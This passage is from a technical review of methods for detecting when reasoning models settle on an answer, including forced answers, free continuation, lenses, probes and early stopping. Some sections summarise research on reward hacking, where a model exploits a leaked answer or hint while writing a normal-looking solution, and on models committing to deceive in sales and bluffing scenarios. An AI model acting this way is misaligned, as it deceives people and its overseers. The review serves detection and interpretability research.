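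|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

In more than half of the multiple-choice traces, the answer never changes from the one the model would have given without reasoning. The same is true of half the multiple-choice traces from gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, compared with 8% of its numerical ones. The questions differ from those in the boundary experiment, so the contrast is a rough guide, but it suggests that the experiment's filter probably removes little in mathematics and a lot in multiple choice.

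The paper mainly reports that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of questions and writes about 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the smoothed rate of answer changes ranges from about 1% for choosing a tool to 76% for numerical answers.

The second number, 760, matches the plain average of the four smoothed figures in the table. Without smoothing, the average would be about 550. The 760 figure also appears to exclude every trace that never switched. If those traces counted, their whole chain would come after the decision, and the tokens after the last switch would make up nearly all of the reasoning in the tool task, rather than the reported 57%. Excluding 98.8% of the 1,000 tool-choice traces leaves about a dozen, which seem to account for a quarter of the weight in the headline average. Including the rest would change the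 average a great deal, so 760 is not a good estimate of how long a typical chain continues after its answer has settled.

Smoothing can also hide a real change of answer. If the model switches in its last sentence or two, the new answer doesn't last long enough to count, and the smoothed trajectory ends on an answer the model didn't give. For most tasks, smoothing moves the last switch earlier by removing late flips. In the short search-query chains it moves the last switch later, presumably because the wait before accepting a new answer takes up a larger part of the chain.

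On three harder benchmarks, Datta and colleagues found that 33–67% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last switched with smoothing, or 16–50% without. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, accuracy was only 5.2%, yet the answer never changed in 39% of traces, so at least six out of seven of those unchanging answers were wrong. An answer may settle early simply because the model can't improve it.

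Like the boundary researchers, Datta and colleagues trained a probe to stop the model early. With a single probe for all tasks, Qwen3-4B used 533 fewer tokens per multiple-choice question and lost 2 points of accuracy. On numerical questions, it used 502 fewer tokens per question and lost 1.3 points. Stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens on multiple choice but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

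Zhou and colleagues were less successful when they replayed 44 stopping rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving MATH-500 problems. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, and those that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy, depending on the rule. Even a perfect rule with access to the correct answers would have gained only 1.8 points, though it would have cut tokens by 39%. Early stopping is therefore mainly a way to save compute.

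### An early date as a sign of a hidden shortcut

It can be useful for an auditor to know that a model could give its final answer surprisingly early. If a hard problem seems to need a page of working, but the model can give its final answer after one sentence of it, the answer may have come from somewhere else. One possibility is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task.

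*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduced a detector based on this idea, called TRACE. In one example, the problem's ID number gives away the answer, and the model uses it while writing an ordinary-looking solution. TRACE cuts the chain at successive points, forces the model to answer at each one, and measures how early those answers start to get a high reward. In mathematics, it detected hacking more than 65% better than the strongest monitor that read only the text, a 72-billion-parameter model.

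TRACE needs a way to score the answers. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, once as written and once with the correct answer added as a hint. They cut the reasoning off every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers each time. The latency is the fraction of the reasoning that the model has written at the first cut where at least four of the five forced answers match its final answer.

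The median latency was 0.727 for ordinary prompts and 0.032 for hinted ones. The AUROC was 0.878, which means that the ordinary run commits later in about 88% of random pairs of one ordinary and one hinted run, counting ties as half. The AUROC rose to 0.931 in the 40 problems that the model solved under both prompts, so wrong answers taking longer to settle don't fully explain the difference. Changing the required share of matching answers made almost no difference to the results.

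The researchers also tested a score based on visible reversals, where the model moves away from its eventual answer and then comes back. They had expected honest reasoning to show these reversals, but the score had an AUROC of 0.520, barely better than guessing.

The hint stays in the prompt when the researchers force an answer, so the model can copy it. Early commitment therefore shows that the model has a usable answer before it has worked one out, but not that it ignored its later reasoning. Shen and colleagues treat early commitment as a reason to suspect hacking, not proof of it. They haven't yet tried the measure on models that learned to exploit a flaw during training.

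False alarms are the main practical obstacle. In the previous experiment, Qwen3-4B gave its final answer from the start on more than half of the multiple-choice questions without any hint, so settling early is normal on such questions. The method makes sense only where the model usually needs to reason, and the auditor has to know when the model settles on an answer to comparable problems without a shortcut. The method could also miss shortcuts that the model finds partway through its reasoning.

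### When the forced answer and the eventual answer differ

Zhou and colleagues made the forced answer differ from the eventual answer at 90 points where their 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer. They inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and replace the correct answer with a wrong one. Answers forced right after that sentence were correct 32.2% of the time and matched the planted answer 64.4% of the time. But when the model was free to continue, it ended up correct in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as the 94.4% without the planted sentence.

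Under the last-switch rule, most of these runs would count as having abandoned their answer and later returned to it. This would move the commitment step past the planted sentence, even though that sentence barely affected their final answers. Forced answers can also be wrong when the text is unaltered. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes prefixes from which a model reaches the right answer if it can continue, but gives only an intermediate result if it has to answer at once.

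## Letting the model continue freely from a partial chain

Since a forced answer can differ from the one the chain would have reached, some researchers use free continuation instead. They cut the chain, return the prefix to the model with nothing added, and sample several new endings. Sampling is necessary because greedy decoding would produce the same ending each time. The recoverability of an answer is the share of endings that reach it. If six of eight continuations from token 60 end in B and two end in C, the recoverability of B at token 60 is 75%.

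The method needs no list of possible answers, no forcing prompt and no access to hidden states. Its weakness is that the model keeps reasoning after the cut, so it can work out an answer that the prefix didn't contain.

### From forking paths to deceptive commitment

The method goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), who were looking for single tokens that change how a text ends. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question. At each position in the response, they took up to ten likely tokens, drew 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by their probability. This gave them a distribution over final answers at every token. They used the distribution at the start, before the model had written anything, as a baseline and measured how far each later distribution had moved from it.

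One question in the study depended on identifying an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model began to write the name Mia Sara. From then on, nearly every continuation gave that wrong answer. The outcome settled as the model wrote the name, so in this example free continuation did not reveal the answer before the text did. The procedure used about a million tokens per response, which limited the study to 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

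In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale to find when a model commits to deceiving someone. They built five scenarios in which the model could gain by deceiving someone, such as a card game with bluffing and a used-car sale, and never told it to deceive. From the same starting situation, they collected one run that ended honestly and one that ended deceptively. They then drew 50 continuations from selected sentence boundaries and recorded the share that were deceptive. They counted a rise of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next as a commitment.

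In the four models tested, the first such rise came on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. Human readers could often spot it in the text. A majority of raters predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpts stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 79% when the excerpts included it.

Only 16–58% of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, contained a rise that large. The other runs didn't necessarily drift into deception gradually, because if a model already deceives nearly every time in a given situation, its deception rate can't rise by another 30 points. gpt-oss-20b may usually have been likely to deceive before it wrote anything, which would explain why only 16% of its deceptive runs had a sharp rise while 71% of its honest runs had an equally sharp fall.

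Removing the commitment sentence might not undo the commitment, because the model could generate the same point in other words. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures this by resampling repeatedly and counting how many rounds a sentence's content survives.

### Eight continuations at nine points

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Hanyang Wang and Mingxuan Zhu used free continuation to argue that models commit to an answer early and then keep writing. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its long reasoning mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. All five configurations answered MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and the four Qwen configurations also attempted HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Wang and Zhu cut each chain at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled eight free continuations from each cut. They also forced an answer at each cut by adding "Therefore,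 the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box.

They define commitment as the first cut at which at least six of the eight continuations are correct, or at least seven for the Qwen models with reasoning mode off. By this rule, the share of tokens that came after commitment was 52–75% on MATH-500, 61–67% on GPQA-Diamond and 85–88% on HumanEval. These results give the headline range of 52–88%.

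The rule tracks the correct answer, so it can't show when the model settles on a wrong one. It also doesn't require recoverability to stay high. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's recoverability on MATH-500 fell from 81% halfway through the chain to 68% at the last cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later text disturbed an answer the model already had. They also limited continuations to about twice the length of the remaining chain, which may have stopped some that began near the end before they reached an answer.

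Expressing commitment as a percentage of the chain can also mislead. Qwen3-32B passed the threshold after 25% of its chain with reasoning mode on and 39% with it off. But its chains were four times as long with the mode on, so it took roughly 700 tokens to pass instead of 270, even though the threshold was easier in that mode.

The table compares the accuracy of one full chain with the two measurements at the 10% cut. All figures are percentages.

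| Model | MATH-500: full chain | Continued from 10% | Forced at 10% | GPQA-Diamond: full chain | Continued from 10% | Forced at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 76 | 70 | 25 | 77 | 64 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 90 | 74 | 21 | 74 | 60 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 82 | 75 | 34 | 81 | 73 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 91 | 76 | 29 | 79 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 92 | 22 | 84 | 82 | 19 |

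The paper gives four different figures for Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on at the 10% cut of MATH-500, and they are easy to confuse:

- **75%** is the average recoverability of the correct answer, apparently over all 500 problems.
- **70%** is the share of problems on which at least six of the eight continuations were correct.
- **34%** is the share of problems on which the forced answer was correct.
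- **82%** appears in the paper as another recoverability figure, but none of its tables supports that. It equals the model's accuracy with a full chain, which is probably what it is.

Forcing failed on 208 of the about 350 problems whose answer was recoverable, or roughly 59%. The abstract reports this rate as 42%, which is the share of all 500 problems.

### Why forcing fails where continuing succeeds

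One of the 208 problems asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% cut ended in −50, but the forced answer was 50, and it kept the wrong sign through 80% of the chain. A plausible reason is that the sum splits into 50 pairs, each worth −1, so the model can get 50 before it has dealt with the sign. Another problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, which is f(f(1)).

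Wang and Zhu classify 30% of the 208 failures as intermediate results like this 4, and 11% as near misses such as a wrong sign. In the other 59%, the model produced only one or two characters.

They relate the gap to total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

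d(free, forced) = max over events E of | P_free(E) − P_forced(E) |

"The answer is correct" is one such event, so the difference in its probability can't exceed the maximum over all events:

recoverability − forced accuracy ≤ d(free, forced)

If the model is correct 75% of the time when it continues freely and 34% of the time when forced to answer, the distance is at least 0.41. The paper gives 0.54 for this case, perhaps because it used only problems the model can solve.

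The bound is valid, but it doesn't explain the gap. Forcing an answer both adds unusual words and removes the rest of the reasoning, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much each change contributes. Wang and Zhu emphasise the unusual words. They predicted that the gap would shrink at later cuts, and it did, falling to about 5 points by 70% of the chain. But it would also shrink if the model simply had less reasoning left to do.

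A test of five wordings is better evidence that the wording matters. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy at the 10% cut ranged from 5% to 41% across the wordings, a much larger effect than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest. But even with the best wording, forced accuracy was 39 points below the recoverability of 80%, and much of that gap could be due to the model losing the chance to keep reasoning.

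### The empty-prefix baseline

In every row of the table, on both benchmarks, the model was 2 to 16 points less accurate when it continued from the first 10% of a chain than when it wrote a full chain from scratch. High average recoverability at the 10% cut is therefore no evidence that the first tenth of the reasoning already held the answer.

The commitment rule has the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, and the first tenth of its chain contains nothing useful. At least six of eight continuations from there will still be correct 96% of the time, so the rule will usually place the commitment at the first cut. In the data, 67–92% of problems passed at the first cut, depending on the model. Many would probably have passed at 0% if Wang and Zhu had applied the rule there. This could also explain why commitment seems to come earlier on easier problems. For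 Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on, the rule places it after 13% of the chain on the easiest MATH-500 level and 32% on the hardest.

Three of the paper's follow-up tests point the same way, though Wang and Zhu read the first two as signs of early or deeply embedded answers:

- On 50 MATH-500 problems, recoverability was already 90% after 2% of the chain, or about 60 tokens.
- Replacing 30% of the tokens in a 10% prefix with random ones lowered recoverability by less than three points, from 97.5% to 94.8%. When the cut came halfway through the chain, the same damage cost 9 points.
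- Continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original chains. The model was doing the remaining reasoning again, not just stating an answer it had ready.

Wang and Zhu include an empty-prefix comparison in an appendix. On problems the models can solve, continuing from the 10% cut was more accurate than starting from scratch by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. These small gains are uncertain because the from-scratch figure is the accuracy of a majority vote among eight chains, while the continuation figure is an average over single continuations.

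In another of the paper's comparisons, the early-stopping method scored 20–37 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than votes among eight chains generated from scratch. But those votes were correct only 38–66% of the time, while a single chain from the same models was correct 74–84% of the time. A vote among eight chains should rarely do so much worse than one chain, so the baseline is probably faulty.

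### Why an average can't reveal commitment

Even with a better baseline, an average over all chains wouldn't show when models commit. Suppose a model ends in B on 60% of its runs. If a researcher cuts many runs at token 60 and samples a new ending for each, about 60% of the new endings will be B, because sampling a prefix and then an ending is the same process as sampling a whole chain.

This holds whether or not the runs have committed. If no run has committed, every prefix leads to B 60% of the time. If every run has, 60% of the prefixes always lead to B and the rest never do. The average is 60% in both cases, and only the spread between prefixes differs. In practice, cutting each chain at a percentage of its length or capping the continuations can shift the average somewhat.

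In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut short chains from five models on four mathematics and science benchmarks and sampled new endings. In most of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the accuracy of the new answers was within a few percentage points of the originals, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

Their main measurement better shows when the model commits to an answer, because it tracks how often a continuation reaches the original chain's final answer, right or wrong. They restrict it to problems the model solves only some of the time, so the outcome is open at the start. The table gives these rates for gpt-oss-20b, in percent, first for chains that ended in a correct answer and then for chains that ended in a wrong one.

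| Benchmark | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45 / 6 | 48 / 9 | 55 / 14 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 60 / 12 | 68 / 18 | 78 / 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 73 / 17 | 79 / 29 | 88 / 43 |
| Brumo 2025 | 68 / 17 | 75 / 18 | 83 / 39 |

On each of these benchmarks, when a chain ended in a wrong answer, fewer than half of the continuations from three quarters of the way through repeated that answer. Most of these chains had apparently not settled on an answer by then. The commitment boundary experiment would probably have missed this, because its filter seems to have removed most wrong answers.

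The rates are higher for correct answers partly because the model often reaches those answers without the prefix. A model that solves a problem half the time from scratch will repeat the correct answer about half the time even if the prefix doesn't help, while any particular wrong answer may be rare. The increase from the first cut to the last is easier to interpret because it shows how much the later text raised the chance of the eventual answer. This increase was 10–18 percentage points for correct answers and 8–26 for wrong ones.

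Free continuation can also distinguish chains that give the same forced answer. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where their model's forced answer was correct. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, 48% of the new continuations ended in the correct answer, compared with 98% at the other points.

### What a claim of commitment needs

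To claim commitment from free continuations, a researcher has to compare recoverability with how often the same model reaches the same answer to the same question from an empty prefix. That answer should be the chain's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. Both rates should be averages over single samples, with the same sampling settings and length limits. Finding when a single chain commits takes more than eight samples, because an estimate from eight can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

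If a model gives the same answer to a question in 98% of runs, no prefix can raise that rate by more than two percentage points. Free continuation therefore can't distinguish a model that settles on the answer at token 60 from one that reliably works it out at token 350. The method is most informative on questions where the model's answers vary between runs.

Even a large rise above the baseline doesn't prove that the model has an answer. Suppose the model solves a geometry problem half the time, depending on whether it thinks of drawing a certain line. Once the chain mentions that line, recoverability might rise to 95%, even though the model hasn't calculated anything yet.

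## Reading the answer from hidden states during reasoning

Free continuation can't distinguish an answer the model already has from one it works out after the cut. Reading the hidden states largely avoids this problem, because most readouts use only the vectors the model has computed by token 60 and don't let it reason any further. Each reading also takes less computation, because it requires only a small calculation instead of generating several new endings.

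| Readout | What goes in | What comes out | What researchers train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One hidden state | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | One hidden state | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | A correction for each layer |
| Patchscopes | One hidden state and a second prompt | The model's response to the second prompt | Usually nothing |
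| Linear probe | One hidden state | A probability for each listed answer | A set of weights for each answer |
| Attention probe | One layer's hidden states across the whole prefix | A probability for each listed answer | Weights for each answer, and for how much each token counts |

### Borrowing the model's own output layer

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer. To predict a token, the model normally rescales its last hidden state to a standard range and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which gives one score per vocabulary token. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

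logit lens(h) = rescale(h) × W

This assumes that the remaining layers add nothing to the running sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the results can be badly wrong. In two of the models they tested, the lens's top choice in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words. Its average probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas those of the smallest and largest models they compared from another family differed by 0.0068 bits. A lens with such a bias could rank answer B first throughout a chain of thought just because it favours the letter B.

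The tuned lens adds a correction, which consists of a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = rescale(A × h + b) × W

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to match the model's final next-token probabilities. Because the target is the model's own output, training doesn't push the lens to learn answers that the model doesn't have. The lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better.

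However, both lenses estimate the next token, and the answer may be hundreds of tokens away. If the model will write "so" as token 61, a perfect tuned lens at token 60 returns "so". The lens can show B only if some middle layer represents B in the form that the output layer decodes. This happened in *MicroLens* (2026), where a small model had to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. The logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning. But *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in an early layer, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

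Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to track answers through the reasoning of nine open-weight models. At the end of each reasoning step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer's token and counted anything above 0.3 as commitment. Because this method tracks only the correct answer, it can't detect when a model commits to a wrong one.

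In one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived an inequality showing that an expression was at least 16, but the lens still gave the answer 16 a probability of 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 with the next sentence, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The lens detected the answer only after the number was in the text and the main step of the derivation was complete. Li and colleagues conclude that, in mathematical derivations, the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

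The tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no verdict as the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, but both use the same output matrix, so they may miss the same things. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens only about 75% of the time, and in nearly every disagreement, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not.

*Patchscopes* (2024) presents a general method for moving a hidden state into a different context. The researcher takes the vector at one token and layer, inserts it at a chosen token and layer while the model processes a second prompt, then lets the model continue. The second prompt might ask the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. The logit lens is a special case of this method. Patchscopes can reveal information that isn't yet in the form the output layer needs, but the result depends on the second prompt, and the model may compute part of the answer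 in the additional layers. An answer found only with Patchscopes may therefore not have been complete in the original hidden state.

### Training a probe on one token or on the whole prefix

A linear probe is trained to recognise the answer directly, so it doesn't depend on the output layer. For each option, it learns a vector of weights w and a constant c, and computes a score from the hidden state h:

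score(B) = w_B · h + c_B

The scores are then rescaled into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' probe for δ also computed a weighted sum of the entries in one hidden state. A linear probe fails if the answer isn't present at the token it reads, or if different tokens represent the answer along different directions.

An attention probe reads one layer's hidden states at every token so far and learns which ones to use. In its simplest form, it has a vector q that determines each token's weight, and it classifies the weighted average:

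weight of token i = exp(q · h_i) ÷ the sum of exp(q · h_j) over all tokens j so far

average = the sum of weight × hidden state over all tokens so far

Suppose the hidden state at token 60 clearly indicates answer B, but those at tokens 61 to 399 do not. A linear probe predicts B at token 60 but not afterward. An attention probe can keep giving token 60 a large weight, so it may predict B through token 399. This makes it a better detector, but its predictions look stable partly because of its design.

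An attention probe can also fail because of poor training. Boppana and colleagues tested different training settings, and their best attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy. The same design with a learning rate 100 times lower stayed at about 25.5%, no better than guessing among four options.

### Early answers to recall questions

Boppana and colleagues used attention probes on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They collected the models' answers to 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and to the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They trained on random prefixes of each MMLU-Redux reasoning chain so that the probes would work at any length. They then tested the probes on 528 new questions and, without retraining,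 on GPQA-Diamond.

The 87.98% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux is an average over all positions in each chain, so the probe must often have found the final answer early. The best single-token linear probe reached 31.85%, but some single tokens may still contain the answer. The linear probes used settings chosen for attention probes, and a single probe can work at every position only if the answer is present in the same form throughout.

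As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. They take this as evidence that their probes read out information instead of computing the answer themselves. But even a powerful probe couldn't learn to predict real answers from random labels, so the control doesn't rule out that the probes compute the answer. The probe's simple design is better evidence, since a weighted average followed by a linear classifier has little capacity to solve exam questions.

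On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answering both predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the language model that read only the text lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. This difference between the benchmarks was larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, as measured by a rate explained in the section on measuring the gap. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions, since MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall and GPQA-Diamond needs several steps of reasoning.

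Some of the drop on GPQA-Diamond could come from moving the probes to an unfamiliar benchmark. Their average accuracy there was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, and further training on GPQA questions hardly changed it, though only 19 questions were used. But forced answering requires no training and its accuracy also started low, so the move to a new benchmark can't be the only cause.

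A single high probe reading is not enough to show when a model has settled on an answer, as two of DeepSeek-R1's chains on MMLU-Redux illustrate. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B stayed above 90% throughout. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in B also rose to 90%, but that answer relied on Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

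### Larger models and earlier answers

Boppana and colleagues also trained probes on four smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, again averaged over all positions, rose with size:

| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 55.4% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 88.0% |

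For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This is probably because larger models can recall more of the answers immediately, while smaller ones have to work them out. But the comparison is imperfect because the four smaller models are built on a different base model, Qwen2.5, and because the probes failed altogether on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers think unstable training may have caused those failures.

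No readout is always best. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes became more accurate. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may depend too much on whatever the model is calculating at that moment. But for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, when the two methods disagreed near the start of the reasoning, forced answers were right more often than the probe.

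### Backtracking and changes in confidence

A remark such as "wait, let me reconsider" is misleading if the model's internal answer never changes. To find out how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues had a second language model mark every step of the written reasoning that contained backtracking, a realisation or a reconsideration of an earlier point. They then selected the chains in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout, which were 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU-Redux.

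Such remarks appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident chains and 4.5% in the less confident ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, these remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but by these figures they are only about twice as common in less confident chains. A remark of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain.

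The remarks were even less useful for telling when a change happened. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the top answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, then checked the following ten steps for reconsiderations. For DeepSeek-R1, these were twice as common after a shift as in other windows on MMLU-Redux, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. The results also depended heavily on the size of the shift and the length of the window.

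### Stopping when the probe is confident

The probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy on MMLU-Redux, so the researchers could use it to decide when to stop the reasoning and take the probe's answer. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues report these results for stopping at 95% confidence:

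| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 80% figure presumably comes from a lower confidence threshold, which would lose more accuracy. Even at a 95% confidence threshold, early stopping on MMLU-Redux lost 3–5% of the original accuracy, so the later reasoning was still correcting some answers. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% confidence threshold saved half of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

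### Answers that appear only near the end

A month earlier, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argued instead in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models plan only a step or two ahead, and that a precise answer becomes readable only shortly before the reasoning ends.

The Tele-Lens readout is a cross between a tuned lens and a probe. It passes one hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which stays fixed. It is trained to predict the model's final answer, whereas other lenses focus on the next token. The researchers applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks. The 12 tasks range from common-sense questions to puzzles that need a long series of steps.

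In the Parity puzzle, the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Tele-Lens gave the final answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. In Cycle, where the model must decide whether a path connects two points, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

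On common-sense questions and MMLU, Tele-Lens detected signs of the answer much earlier. Xu and colleagues regard these signs as a vague impression rather than a plan, because on nearly every task the early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave with its reasoning turned off.

Tele-Lens was also used to predict how long the reasoning would be. Its predictions seemed accurate for Parity, but there the length of the reasoning mostly depends on the length of the input, which the model can already see. In Cycle, the length depends on the path between the two points, and the early predictions were unreliable.

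### Tasks, readers and positions

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on eight of the tasks, with and without reasoning. The last column gives the share of questions on which Tele-Lens was confident about the final answer within the first five tokens of reasoning. For a question with four options, Xu and colleagues' confidence threshold requires one option to have a probability of roughly 91–94%.

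| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Confident early reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 77.6% | 82.3% | 16.2% |
| MMLU | 78.8% | 91.4% | 12.4% |
| Questions about a text (QuALITY) | 92.6% | 97.3% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 42.6% | 63.8% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K | 49.0% | 97.9% | 0% |
| MATH | 39.3% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Parity | 46.8% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Cycle | 45.4% | 96.6% | 0% |

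Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B does no better than guessing on Parity and Cycle. A more sensitive readout would probably not help much, because the model doesn't seem able to produce the answer early. On GPQA, both studies found little sign of an early answer. Zhang and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since the model committed late when it judged whether a sum was even and early when it compared two sums.

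The choice of readout also matters, most clearly on QuALITY. Qwen3-32B answers 92.6% of these questions correctly without reasoning, but Tele-Lens gave a confident early reading on only 3.2% of them. Some of the other readings may have been correct but not confident. Still, the model could evidently have answered many more questions at that point than Tele-Lens could detect. The late times that Xu and colleagues report for such questions are therefore only upper limits on when the model settles on an answer.

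On MMLU, Tele-Lens was confident from the start on 12.4% of questions for Qwen3-32B and 30.4% for the specially trained 7-billion-parameter model. The attention probe also had to stay confident until the end, yet it was at least 90% confident throughout on 41% of DeepSeek-R1's chains. The models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the readout alone.

Reading a single token may work so poorly at the start because of the token's position. One of Qwen3-32B's Parity chains begins "Okay, let's see", and there is no obvious reason for the model to store an answer at tokens like these. An attention probe can also use the tokens of the question. Later in the chain, Xu and colleagues found confident readings only at scattered positions, mostly near the end. The most certain readings were also the most informative. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average uncertainty of the five most certain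 readings in a chain distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 when they used 20 readings.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also shows that a probe's accuracy depends on which tokens it reads. In the paper's grid world, gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A probe detected whether the model was carrying the key with 100% accuracy from the last three tokens of the prompt, but with 89.5% accuracy from the last three tokens of the reasoning. This fact is in the prompt, so the model could still look it up there.

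### What changes in the hidden states around commitment

In the same study, the researchers also looked for a change in the hidden states at the moment of commitment, without training a probe to recognise an answer. They had already used forced answers to find when the model's preferred move settled. They then averaged the hidden states at layer 15 over each sentence of reasoning and sorted a sample of these averages into 12 clusters by similarity, using no information about moves or commitment.

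One cluster, C10, contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model committed, compared with 5.9% of control sentences from similar positions in the same decisions. It was also 1.6 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, whether from a good move to a bad one or the reverse. The cluster therefore seems to reflect revising a decision rather than correcting an error.

C10 would still be a poor detector because it misses 86% of commitments and most of its sentences aren't commitments. The average decision had about 120 sentences, only one of which was the commitment sentence. If C10 is as common elsewhere as in the control sentences, only about one in 50 of its sentences marks a commitment. Some of the clusters may also reflect what the model is writing about, since 68% of sentences before commitment described the grid, compared with 29% afterwards.

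The model didn't usually correct its description of the grid when it committed to a move. The researchers asked it about its surroundings at many points in the reasoning, and its reports were 82.8% accurate before commitment and 83.0% accurate afterwards. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether one of these reports was correct.

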